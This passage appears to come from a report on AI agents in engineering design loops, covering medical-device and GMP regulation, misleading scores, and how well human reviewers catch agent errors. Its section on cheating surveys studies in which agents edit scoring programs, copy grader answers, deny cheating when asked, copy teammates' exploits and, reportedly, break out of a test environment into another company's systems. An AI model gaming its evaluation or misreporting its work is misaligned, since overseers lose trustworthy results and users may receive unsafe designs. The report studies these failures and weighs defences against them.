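For medical devices, the FDA has gone further with advance agreement on changes. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device with AI software. According to the FDA's guidance on these plans, a plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes, how the device should perform after each one, whether a person or software will make it, and whether it will be the same on every device. All of them must keep the device within its intended use.
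- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model if necessary, test the change against criteria fixed in advance, and deliver the update. A change that fails the test does not go out.
- The impact assessment compares the changed device with the original, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and considers how the changes affect one another.

The motorised hip frame in Wagh's thesis shows how this might work if a company sold it as a medical device. Its loop adjusts the strength and delay of the help within fixed ranges. Choosing another value inside those ranges is arguably ordinary use of the device, like turning up a hearing aid. In that case the original application has to show that every combination in the ranges is safe, since the loop could reach any of them. The plan would cover changes to the loop itself, such as these:

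| Planned change | Test before release | Effects to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the maximum help from 30% to 35% of the force of the wearer's own hips | Supervised walks on ramps and stairs at the new maximum | Loss of balance |
| Learn only from the wearer's recent ratings | Simulated wearers whose preferences change, then a short trial | Settings that follow a passing mood |
| Install a newer vision-language model | Several hundred recorded requests, with at least as many understood correctly as before | Requests that only the old model understood |

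Each change might pass its own test and still be risky in combination with another. If the new model occasionally confuses "less" with "more", that error is more serious when the maximum is 35%. So the manufacturer would also have to test the new model at the new maximum.

No plan could include a clinical trial for every wearer's personal settings. The manufacturer would instead have to test the method that produces the settings and the software that keeps them within the ranges and restores an earlier setting when something goes wrong. A plan also can't cover changes that nobody can describe beforehand. The manufacturer would need a new application if the agent wrote new control code for the frame or began to adapt it for running. A plan can't cover unannounced updates by an LLM vendor either, so the manufacturer would need a contract that fixes the version until it has tested the next one.

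Such a plan combines the two approaches. It keeps the tested version in place between updates and matches the evidence for each update to what could go wrong.

### Responses to the European draft

The consultation on Annex 22 ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. It received about 1,300 comments according to EMA (2026), or 5,600 according to McGhee, whose count may include comments on two related documents open for consultation at the same time. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that one of the main messages was that the rules shouldn't ban particular technologies such as LLMs outright.

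ISPE wants companies to be free to use adaptive, probabilistic and generative models in critical work if they can justify it with a risk assessment. It objects to sorting all uses into critical and non-critical, because risk comes in degrees, and recommends a graduated scheme like the FDA's. It also complains that the draft never defines "direct impact", so cautious companies might apply the rules to far more systems than necessary. Finally, it proposes deleting most of the detail on keeping test data separate, which would make compliance easier but remove some protection against testing a model on data it was trained on.

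IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a position paper from the international association of research-based drug companies, calls the draft very prescriptive. IFPMA suggests that plans agreed in advance could eventually allow models that update themselves in production. It also wants regulators to hold AI to the same standard as the people doing the work now, but few companies have measured how well those people perform. Both organisations speak for an industry that would benefit from looser rules. IFPMA does concede that people tend to accept automated results without checking them thoroughly, which may weaken human oversight.

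The drafters had already been discussing three options, which Alstrup described in December 2025: keep the exclusion, allow LLMs in critical uses under human oversight, or allow them with technical guardrails that block or contain bad output. He doubted that people could review large volumes of AI output effectively. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, says in Bioprocess Online's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters will decide whether to judge a model by its impact on patients and product quality instead of by whether it is deterministic.

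To help with that decision, the EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. According to the event page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked how reliably guardrails catch invented data, how a company can keep the guardrails validated when the underlying model changes, and what happens when they run on a supplier's computers. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

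The EMA had invited academics, regulators and industry experts, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists lead speakers from industry associations on all six topics. The drafters may therefore have heard more about how to permit LLMs than about what limits to set. Drapeau interprets the workshop as a sign that regulators are seriously reconsidering the exclusion, but the EMA has announced no decision.

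### Where the documents stand in December 2026

Annex 22 is not yet in force, and the published version is still the July 2025 text, which excludes LLMs. In February the EMA expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026. The EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give a later date of early 2027. Drapeau reports that the inspectors' group plans to send its final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026.

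The FDA's seven-step guidance is also still a draft, and the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still lists the January 2025 version. A year later, the FDA and the EMA jointly published ten principles for using AI in drug development. Al-Faruque (2026), in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*, describes their approach as risk-based and covering a product's whole life cycle. IFPMA notes that the principles don't specifically address manufacturing. *FDA AI Guidance 2026* (2026), an overview by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, says the FDA's drug centre plans separate guidance on manufacturing, but that the agenda may change.

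The only final guidance on change control plans covers devices with AI software, so manufacturers can already use the plans for those devices. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* reports that the FDA's device centre also made it a priority for 2026 to finish a document on predetermined plans. This is probably the 2024 draft that would extend the plans to medical devices in general.

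## Does a better score mean a better design?

Automatic checks and evidence matched to risk both depend on the numbers a loop produces, and those numbers can be misleading in three ways. The requirements may leave something out, or state it so that a design can meet it without being better. The simulation may be inaccurate for the kind of design the loop ends up with. Or the agent may interfere with the evaluation, for example by changing the program that calculates the score.

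One way to see why optimisation makes such errors worse is to split the score into two parts:

s(x) = v(x) + e(x),

where x is the design, s its score, v its real value to the user and e the evaluator's error. A loop looks for designs with a high s, and it can get there by raising e as well as v. An error that hardly matters for ordinary designs can therefore be large in the winning design. Measuring the winner again won't remove a systematic error.

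Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of LLM evaluation and safety and found the same pattern in test scores and in the reward signals that train LLMs. They don't claim that all these failures have one cause, and fixing one kind of error can leave the others uncorrected.

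### Requirements that a design can meet without improving

A stent gets shorter as it expands. In the pilot sessions, the LLM gave three one-call answers with the part identified as a stent, and two of them made the stent longer. A longer stent that shortens by the same number of millimetres loses a smaller percentage of its length, with no benefit to the patient. The original is 38.7 mm long and shortens by 1.33 mm, or 3.4%. At 41 mm, the maximum length allowed, the same shortening would be 3.2%. Starostina and colleagues therefore set the limit on shortening in millimetres.

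Nothing suggests the LLM was trying to deceive anyone, but the change still fits the definition of reward hacking because it improves the percentage without improving the stent. With the sagging aluminium beam, by contrast, the only problem was a missing limit. Loops also tend to reduce any margin that isn't protected by a requirement. In the structural-design loop, for example, the average safety factor fell by about a third.

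### Simulations that are wrong where the optimiser goes

The simulation fixes three points on the stent's middle ring to stop the stent from sliding or turning. A real blood vessel has no such points, and they put extra load on the six crowns next to them. When the LLM received the results without being told what they described, it moved a link away from one of these crowns. The data did show high strain there, but the supports caused it. To check for this effect, the researchers also calculate the score without those six crowns.

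Tosca, the commercial optimiser, contains no LLM but went wrong in a similar way. Its target was the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, which had fallen by 39% by the end of the run. The strain score, which the researchers cared about, improved early and then stayed only 3 to 9% below the original. Strain built up in small patches around the links and supports, which Tosca had to leave unchanged, and reached 0.47 at one spot.

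Two faults contributed to this result. The patches weren't part of Tosca's target, so nothing in the optimization protected them. The material data also end at a strain of about 0.18, beyond which the simulation keeps the stress constant, so the metal could stretch much further without raising the stress that Tosca was set to lower. Even Tosca's best valid design from this start, 10% better by the score, was 5% worse at its most strained spot, while the agent's winning design improved by 32% on both measures. The researchers chose Tosca's settings, so the results are stronger evidence of the risk of stand-in targets than of a weakness in the program.

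An agent that writes its own simulation can make such mistakes without noticing. Starostina and colleagues asked six LLMs to set up a simulation of a bar whose best design was already known. Five produced a working study in most sessions. The weakest model accepted simulations that ran without errors but measured the wrong thing, and reported success. For this reason, a person still writes the set-up for the stent loop.

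### The stent in a fuller simulation

Testing a design in a better model that the agent has never used can show how much of a gain is real. Dirk Steglich, who had helped develop such a model for this stent, used it to test one of the agent's pilot designs, which had scored 25% better than the original in the reduced model.

The two models differ substantially. The fuller one includes crimping, the step that squeezes the stent onto the balloon and bends the crowns in the opposite direction to expansion. It also accounts for magnesium behaving differently in tension and compression, and tracks the growth of tiny pores that join up as the metal fails. It uses data for a different magnesium alloy, ZX10, which accumulates damage quickly.

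| Measure in the fuller simulation | Agent's design compared with the original |
|---|---|
| 90th percentile of crown strains | 14% lower |
| Most strained crown | 24% lower |
| Damage at the worst spot, fully expanded | 63% lower |
| Stent diameter at which pores there start to join | 16.1 mm instead of 15.2 mm |
| Share of metal past that point, fully expanded | 8.6% instead of 7.0% |
| Force needed for crimping | about 16% higher |

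The gain in the main measure shrank from 25% to 14%. The physics and the alloy changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The worst spot, where a stent would probably break first, improved far more than you would expect from the score.

The last two rows of the table show where the agent's design is worse. It relieves the worst spots by spreading the strain over more of the metal, so more of the metal exceeds the damage threshold. The loop's score misses this because it covers only the most strained crowns. The loop couldn't have limited the crimping force either, because the reduced model doesn't simulate crimping. In the fuller simulation, the tips of facing crowns also touched when the stent was fully crimped.

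Full expansion takes the stent to about 23 mm, so in ZX10 both designs exceed the damage threshold long before they are fully open. The check shows that the agent's design is less damaged than the original, but not that it would survive in this alloy. It also covers only one pilot design. The main run's winning design, which achieved the 32% gain, has been tested only in the reduced model.

### How often agents cheat on tests

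An agent can also raise its score by interfering with the scoring, though most measurements of this come from software tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 LLMs from 2024 and 2025 on tasks such as cleaning data, tracing a fault through log files and making a program faster. Every task could be solved honestly but also offered shortcuts, such as copying answers from a file meant for the grader. A grading program that the agent couldn't access checked the results, and another program searched the run logs for six kinds of cheating.

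The cheating rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman checked 100 runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed cases. He also made harder versions of the tasks, which had the same shortcuts but took about twice as much work to complete honestly. All 13 models cheated more on these, and the two Claude models' rates rose from 0% to 1.8% and 1.2%. Chance could explain those two increases, but not the rise across all 13 models. A low rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't cheat on a difficult design problem.

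In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) let agents improve small machine-learning models in a workspace that also contained the scoring program. The instructions didn't mention changing that program, but the agents edited it in half of the 960 runs with each LLM. This figure counts any edit, deliberate or not. Two versions of the agent each did half of the runs, so one version may have edited the program every time and the other never. Both LLMs, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, are also far smaller and older than the models in current design loops.

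In late 2025, CAISI, the AI testing centre of the US standards agency, reviewed the logs of its own agent tests. An LLM searched the logs for suspicious behaviour, and people confirmed each successful cheat. Successful cheating was rare on most tests. In 498 software repair tasks, o4-mini passed five by satisfying the tests without properly fixing the fault, and o3 passed two by looking up a later version of the code. Attempts were much more common. In one set of 40 security puzzles, all 14 models tried at least once to guess the secret answer, but never succeeded.

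In a set of 15 security tasks, several models found ways to trigger the result the grader checked for without solving the problem. They often succeeded on the same few tasks, which were much easier to game than the others. In those cases, the weakness was as much in the grader as in the models.

The most recent figures are in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The company keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. The rates in the table come from the tracker and from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

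| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include both tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one example from Faisal, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using. In a design loop, that would be closer to a missing requirement than to interference with the evaluator.

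NIST, the agency that runs CAISI, warned that cheating could become a bigger threat if more capable models are also better at finding new ways to cheat. Gray Swan's results don't show a simple trend like that, since GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models and has the lowest cheating rate. But even at a rate of 0.8%, a company that ran 100 independent design sessions would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of at least one cheat. The company would probably pick the session with the best score, and a session with a false score has a good chance of being that one.

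Asking the agent whether it cheated isn't much help. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most wouldn't admit to cheating when asked. Reading the model's written reasoning works better but doesn't catch every case. In Thaman's tests, models openly justified the shortcut in their reasoning in 72% of exploits, often as a way to save time, and gave no justification in the other 28%.

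Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, using six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". A design loop usually keeps earlier attempts in its session history, so an agent could copy an exploit that the evaluator has already caught. Removing the exploit from the history is a sensible precaution.

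### LLM judges and user ratings

No simulation can score whether a report is clear or a web page is pleasant to use, so some loops use another LLM as the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops, mostly to improve an LLM's instructions for reviewing contracts. In one case, the judge favoured explanations that used certain legal terms, so the optimiser changed the instructions to require those terms in every explanation. The judge then accepted 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, although the reviewing LLM was no better at finding problems in the contracts.

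Pan and colleagues had already described this kind of reward hacking in 2024. The model's weights don't change, but revising text in response to feedback is enough to exploit the weakness in the judge.

An LLM judge can also misjudge a design that was not optimised for its score. Wahi's judge gave one program 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its style, while a human expert gave it 1 because it would eventually run out of memory. Rewriting the judge's criteria over four rounds did not bring its scores closer to the reference scores. Having the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. However, for 39 of the 54 programs, the reference scores came from another LLM that Wahi had adjusted to match human experts.

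The software around the judge can fail too. The optimiser once replaced the judge's criteria with a meaningless placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, and the software recorded a score of 3 out of 5 for each. Since 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the placeholder. A design loop would have the same weakness if a crashed simulation counted as zero stress. The stent loop avoids this by giving any design that fails to build or solve a score of 0.25, far worse than the original design's 0.16.

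These results also weaken the evidence for the hearing-aid adviser, because an LLM graded its safety. No loop optimised the advice for that grade, but the LLM could still have graded it too generously.

User ratings measure whether people like a design, which may differ from whether it helps them. A hearing-aid wearer might prefer a quiet setting because it is comfortable, but understand less speech with it. A loop that raises the rating would then make the hearing aid worse at its main job. LLMs add a bias called sycophancy, in which they sometimes agree with a user despite contrary evidence. According to Ulurmak and Kurban, its strength depends on the task and on how the developer trained the model. Periodically testing how well the wearer understands speech would show whether the hearing aid was becoming more comfortable but less helpful.

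### What each remedy catches

No single safeguard covers all three problems:

| Remedy | Missing or badly stated requirement | Wrong simulation | Interference by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute limits, fixed in advance | catches misleading percentages | misses it | misses it |
| Evaluator that the agent can't edit | misses it | misses it | catches most of it |
| Test cases that nobody can pass | misses it | catches some errors | catches stolen answers |
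| Tests withheld until the end | catches it if a test covers it | catches it if the tests use better physics | catches tailoring to the visible tests |
| Second, independent model | can reveal it | catches errors that the models don't share | catches false scores |

Starostina and colleagues wrote down the objective, the limits and their tolerances before the first call to the LLM. If they later applied a looser limit, they reported it next to the original and labelled it as looser. They also counted two designs as different only if their scores differed by more than 0.004, the noise from rebuilding a design. These rules keep both the researchers and the agent from shifting the target after seeing the results, but they don't cover limits that nobody thought to set, such as one on the crimping force.

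**A protected evaluator.** Atinafu and Cohen tested two defences against cheating. The first calculated the score with a clean copy of the scoring program outside the agent's workspace, and the second blocked access to the test answers during training. Against a scripted attacker, each defence alone stopped one kind of cheating but had no effect on the other, and the two together stopped every attack. The first defence alone ended successful tampering by ordinary agents, but made their runs 25 to 31% longer. Thaman combined several measures, including stricter checks and less access to files, and cut the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed about as many tasks as before.

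However, isolation can fail. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Even a perfectly protected evaluator can be wrong. Tosca never altered its simulation, but the strain score still diverged from its target.

**Unpassable tests.** A test that can't be passed legitimately can expose cheating, as Wahi discovered by accident. One of 47 test cases mistakenly required the LLM to report an ordinary full stop as a serious breach of contract. Some runs still passed all 47 because the LLM had found stored copies of the expected answers. Without access to them, it passed 68.1% of the cases.

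Engineers could plant a similar case in a design loop by asking for the aluminium beam with a height of at most 20 mm and a stress of at most 150 MPa. A beam within that height limit would have a stress of at least 250 MPa, so a reported success would mean either interference or a faulty evaluator. The method does little to detect subtler gaming, such as the favoured legal terms, which raised the score without making it perfect. A capable agent might also recognise the planted case and fail it on purpose.

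*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in otherwise ordinary tasks, so that software, rather than people or LLM judges, can identify an agent that cheats by taking one. An agent that finds a shortcut nobody planted would not be detected this way.

A loop can't tailor a design to tests withheld from it, but a small set of withheld tests is weak evidence. On Wahi's largest set of cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases available to the loop and by 10.5 points on the 19 withheld cases. Wahi considers the similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence. But the gain on the withheld cases was only two more passes, and repeating an unchanged test often changed the result by one case. On the smaller sets, which had four to eight withheld cases, each withheld case accounted for 12 to 25 points.

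Withholding tests may also lead an agent to invent results. In Thaman's longer tasks, cheating rose sharply at the fifth step, the first that the agents couldn't check themselves. The withheld tests would expose invented results, but only if someone runs them before using the design. The tests also become less useful if engineers send the design back to the loop each time it fails, because the repeated failures gradually reveal what the tests contain.

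**A second model**, the fuller stent simulation, was the only check in the study that could reveal the higher crimping force. It also showed that the reduced model had probably overstated the gain. It would be too slow to run every round but is practical for a final candidate. Two models can still share a mistake, such as a wrong assumption about how hard the balloon pushes, whereas a physical test doesn't depend on such assumptions. For the battery molecules, only a laboratory measurement showed how far off the predicted potentials were.

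## Do human reviewers catch the loop's mistakes?

A fuller simulation or a withheld test protects users only if somebody reads the result and can reject the design. That person needs the competence and authority that supporters of human approval ask for, but also enough time to do more than skim a summary. They also need evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as a separate calculation or a measurement.

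Engineers at two simulation companies told Wong (2026, *Catching Your AI's Hallucination*) that people usually can't spot a wrong result unless they already know roughly what the right one looks like. One of the engineers, Santosh Kini of Keysight, recommends checking that similar inputs give similar results and confirming the AI's answer with an established solver.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms, in which people either follow wrong advice or fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. A reviewer might approve a bracket because the agent reports that it passes, or never ask about deflection because no warning appeared.

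*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and, less sharply, from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

The bias also grows as an answer becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is a concern for design review because someone reviewing a stent design depends on a simulation, whereas a radiologist can look at the image again.

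### Three studies with planted errors

The most detailed evidence comes from software. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the supplied checks but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. One billing program, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

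Although the participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows how far they got.

| Step | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
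| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Most people checked the code, but many chose checks that couldn't expose the fault. The success rate was 17% among beginners and 57% among advanced programmers, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Successful tasks took 10.8 minutes on average and failed ones 5.8, although some of the extra time was spent on the repair.

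A design reviewer faces a similar problem when a part passes every simulated limit but has a fault those limits don't cover. The 39% figure doesn't carry over to design review, because it depends on which defects the researchers chose. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Experienced engineers with a real product at stake might do better than these participants, who were 35 or younger and mostly intermediate programmers. But a programmer can test a suspicion in seconds, while someone reviewing the stent would wait two hours for even the reduced model to run.

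*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations.

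The drop was probably larger on the three faulty cases, since the average includes three cases with sound advice. The trial doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without AI, because both groups had it. The main lesson for design review is that general training about AI doesn't remove the bias. An engineer may depend even more on AI than these physicians, who could work out a diagnosis from the written case.

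*Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions* (Rape, 2026) is the closest match in subject but the weakest evidence. During two exams, 24 students had to find and correct errors in AI-written solutions. They averaged 21.2 points out of 25 on these questions and 19.1 on ordinary problems. However, on a stress concentration question where the AI's solution was fundamentally flawed, students scored 18, while those who solved an ordinary problem on the same topic scored 21.3. It may be harder to reject a whole approach than to correct a slip, but this was one question with 12 students in each group. The grades also include credit for explanations, so they don't show what share of the errors students found.

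### Why design loops are hard to review

One reason is the number of designs. At 10.8 minutes each, reviewing the 36,000 mixtures in OpenAI's protein experiment would take one person 6,480 hours, or more than three working years.

A single design can also be too much to review. The later stent designs each have about 1,200 parameters, and a reviewer would struggle to see what had changed from a list of them. The 27 to 40 values that describe the repeated shapes would be far easier to check. Presentation also affects decisions. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025) reports that engineers chose different AI-generated designs depending on whether they saw pictures, performance figures or both.

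The agent's explanations may not describe how it made its choices, and they can make its mistakes harder to catch. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people who checked answers an agent had found on the web. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, they found errors faster with the display, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, an LLM misled physicians, and showing them its reasoning didn't reduce the effect.

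An agent's predictions are more useful to a reviewer than its reasons, because a simulation can prove the predictions wrong. For instance, a reviewer could see that the stent agent's predictions were usually too optimistic.

The hardest errors to notice are in the simulation itself. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives an example from simulations that track atoms in tiny time steps. If the user asks for steps of 2 femtoseconds, the results remain valid if the agent uses 1, but the thermodynamics are wrong if it uses 3, even though the simulation finishes and the output looks plausible. Only someone who reads the script would notice the error. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) points out that an agent may also remove a requested feature because the simulation crashes with it.

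Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, measured how common such errors are. They asked three LLMs to set up 220 simulations and let each LLM repair its files using the error messages. Between 74% and 83% of the simulations then ran, but about half of those had substantially different physics from what was requested, such as a missing heat source or a wrong boundary condition. They also wrote software that reconstructs the equations from the input file and lists where they differ from the intended ones. When the LLMs received this list instead of the error messages, the share of all cases that ran with the wrong physics fell from about 40% to between 28% and 31%. A human reviewer could use the same list, which is much shorter than the input file.

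Comparison with an independent model also catches mistakes. In Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, an agent built valid factory simulations in 93 of 108 attempts. The other 15 ran normally but gave wrong answers, and only comparison with reference models exposed them all. An agent also rebuilt a published model of a welding workshop, and comparing the two versions revealed an error in the published one, which human experts had built.

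### When to review

Reviewing every round lets a person stop a bad idea early. In *Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support and Visualization for LLM-Assisted Structural Simulations*, Yarmohamadi describes a system that won't start a finite-element analysis until an engineer has confirmed all the settings. This is practical for the simple beams it handles, which have few settings. For the stent, reviewing every round would require someone to be available throughout a 35-hour run, or the loop would have to wait overnight.

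Frequent approval can also dull attention. In the Python study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the effect as suggestive. If the effect is real, a reviewer who has just approved a run of good designs is more likely to miss a flaw in the next one.

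Reviewing at set stages concentrates the reviewers' effort. For the stent, an engineer could approve the requirements and the simulation set-up before the first round, check the first design that meets every limit, and study the final candidate before anyone makes a sample. A mistake between these reviews wastes simulations but can't hurt a patient. Mistakes can do more harm when a loop acts on people or uses up samples. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents during the run because some actions are costly or irreversible, and reviewing the output comes too late to prevent them.

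Reviewing only exceptions, such as designs close to a limit or with a badly wrong prediction, takes the least reviewer time. How much time it takes depends on how well the software identifies those exceptions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

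Silent errors don't trigger exceptions. For example, Pharmaceutical Online reports that the quality team approved every rating from the tool that rated manufacturing problems at a drug company's packaging site, and each rating looked plausible. Someone noticed the error only after comparing several months of ratings across sites. A company that reviews exceptions therefore also needs to check a random sample of the other designs and look for patterns across many runs.

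For a loop that only runs simulations, human review works best at set stages, with exceptions reviewed in between. It makes sense for a person to approve each change that is irreversible or could injure someone, unless the change stays within a range that a person has already approved.

### Testing a reviewer with planted errors

The draft of Annex 22 would let a company test a model less if a person makes the final decision. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the company would then have to monitor that person's performance as it does for any other manual process. It could do this directly by planting errors and checking whether the person catches them, a method Drapeau also suggests for qualifying reviewers.

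A test for design reviewers could work as follows:

1. Engineers prepare faulty designs with the kinds of error the loop could make, such as a wrong support, a missing limit or a feature that the agent has dropped.
2. They mix these with sound designs in the reviewer's normal work, without revealing which are which.
3. They record which faults the reviewer catches, how many sound designs the reviewer rejects, and how long each review takes.
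4. They remove every planted design before anyone can build it.

The formula for the number of tablets to test also gives the number of errors to plant. If a reviewer catches all 59 planted errors, the company can be 95% confident that the reviewer's miss rate is below 5%. If the company wants to allow one miss, it must plant 93 errors to reach the same conclusion.

A short test shows little, because a reviewer who misses 30% of errors still has a 17% chance of catching all five in a five-error test. The result also applies only to the mix of errors tested. If only ten of the 59 errors involve missing limits, a perfect score rules out only miss rates of 26% or more for that type. But requiring a perfect score would fail many good reviewers, since someone who misses only 1% of errors has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59.

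A reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault, so a measure of reviewers' accuracy should also count the sound designs they reject. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If a design reviewer had the same rates and 20 of 1,000 designs were faulty, the reviewer would reject about 9 faulty designs and 98 sound ones, and let about 11 faulty designs through.

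The experts caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so a test with obvious faults would overstate how well a reviewer catches errors. The experts also often disagreed with a wrong rating without changing their own, so a test should record whether the reviewer actually stopped the design. Even then, reviewers who expect a test may check more carefully than usual.

### Can a second agent share the work?

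Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2026), in *Supervising Ralph Wiggum*, tested a supervising agent on the design of a 400-volt battery pack. The pack had to have as much capacity as possible while fitting in a fixed space, supplying 48 amperes and staying at or below 60 °C. They compared three systems, running each 30 times. In the first, a single design agent revised its work after each evaluation. In the second, the agent also had instructions to assess its own progress. In the third, a separate agent assessed the design agent's progress, named the main obstacle and suggested a strategy.

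| System | Average capacity (ampere-hours) | Average number of designs tried |
|---|---|---|
| Design agent alone | 72 | 9.1 |
| Design agent that assesses itself | 106 | 9.1 |
| Design agent with a supervising agent | 141 | 9.4 |

The supervising agent seems to have helped the design agent abandon a poor approach. The agent working alone more often dealt with heat by spacing the cells further apart, which left room for fewer of them. It is better to connect more cells in parallel, which reduces the current I in each cell and therefore the heat it gives off, I²R, where R is the cell's resistance. Going from 20 parallel strings to 75 cuts each cell's current from 2.4 to 0.64 amperes and its heat by a factor of 14, while also raising the capacity.

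Both agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the gain didn't require a different model. Xu and colleagues measured how good the designs were, but not how many errors the supervising agent caught. Ordinary software checked the limits, and all but one of the 90 runs produced a valid design. The task set no limit on weight or cost, and the most common design under supervision had 8,100 cells. A supervising agent that saw only the same task and scores would have little reason to object to a pack that size, even if the buyer needed a light or cheap one. Both agents also relied on a simulation that ignores heat conduction, so they would share any error this causes.

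Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of 11 AI systems caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no new errors, so using different models helps more than repeating one. But the systems tend to miss the same errors. If they missed errors independently, the chance that all 11 would miss a given error would be about 1 in 6,500. All 11 missed seven of the errors, each of which Litvak had made by deleting something from a paper. A design brief that leaves out a deflection limit has the same kind of error.

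Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which can take up a human reviewer's time. In a controlled study described in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), expert programmers who received AI-written code reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. Two agents may also share habits from similar training, and *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* warns that LLM judges may favour their own output.

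A second agent is therefore useful for suggesting better strategies and finding some errors. Ideally, it uses a different model and doesn't see the first agent's reasons, but even then its approval shouldn't count as an independent signature.

### Is review a formality?

A company shouldn't count a human reviewer's approval as a safeguard if the reviewer has only five minutes, reads only the agent's summary and has no authority to delay the product.

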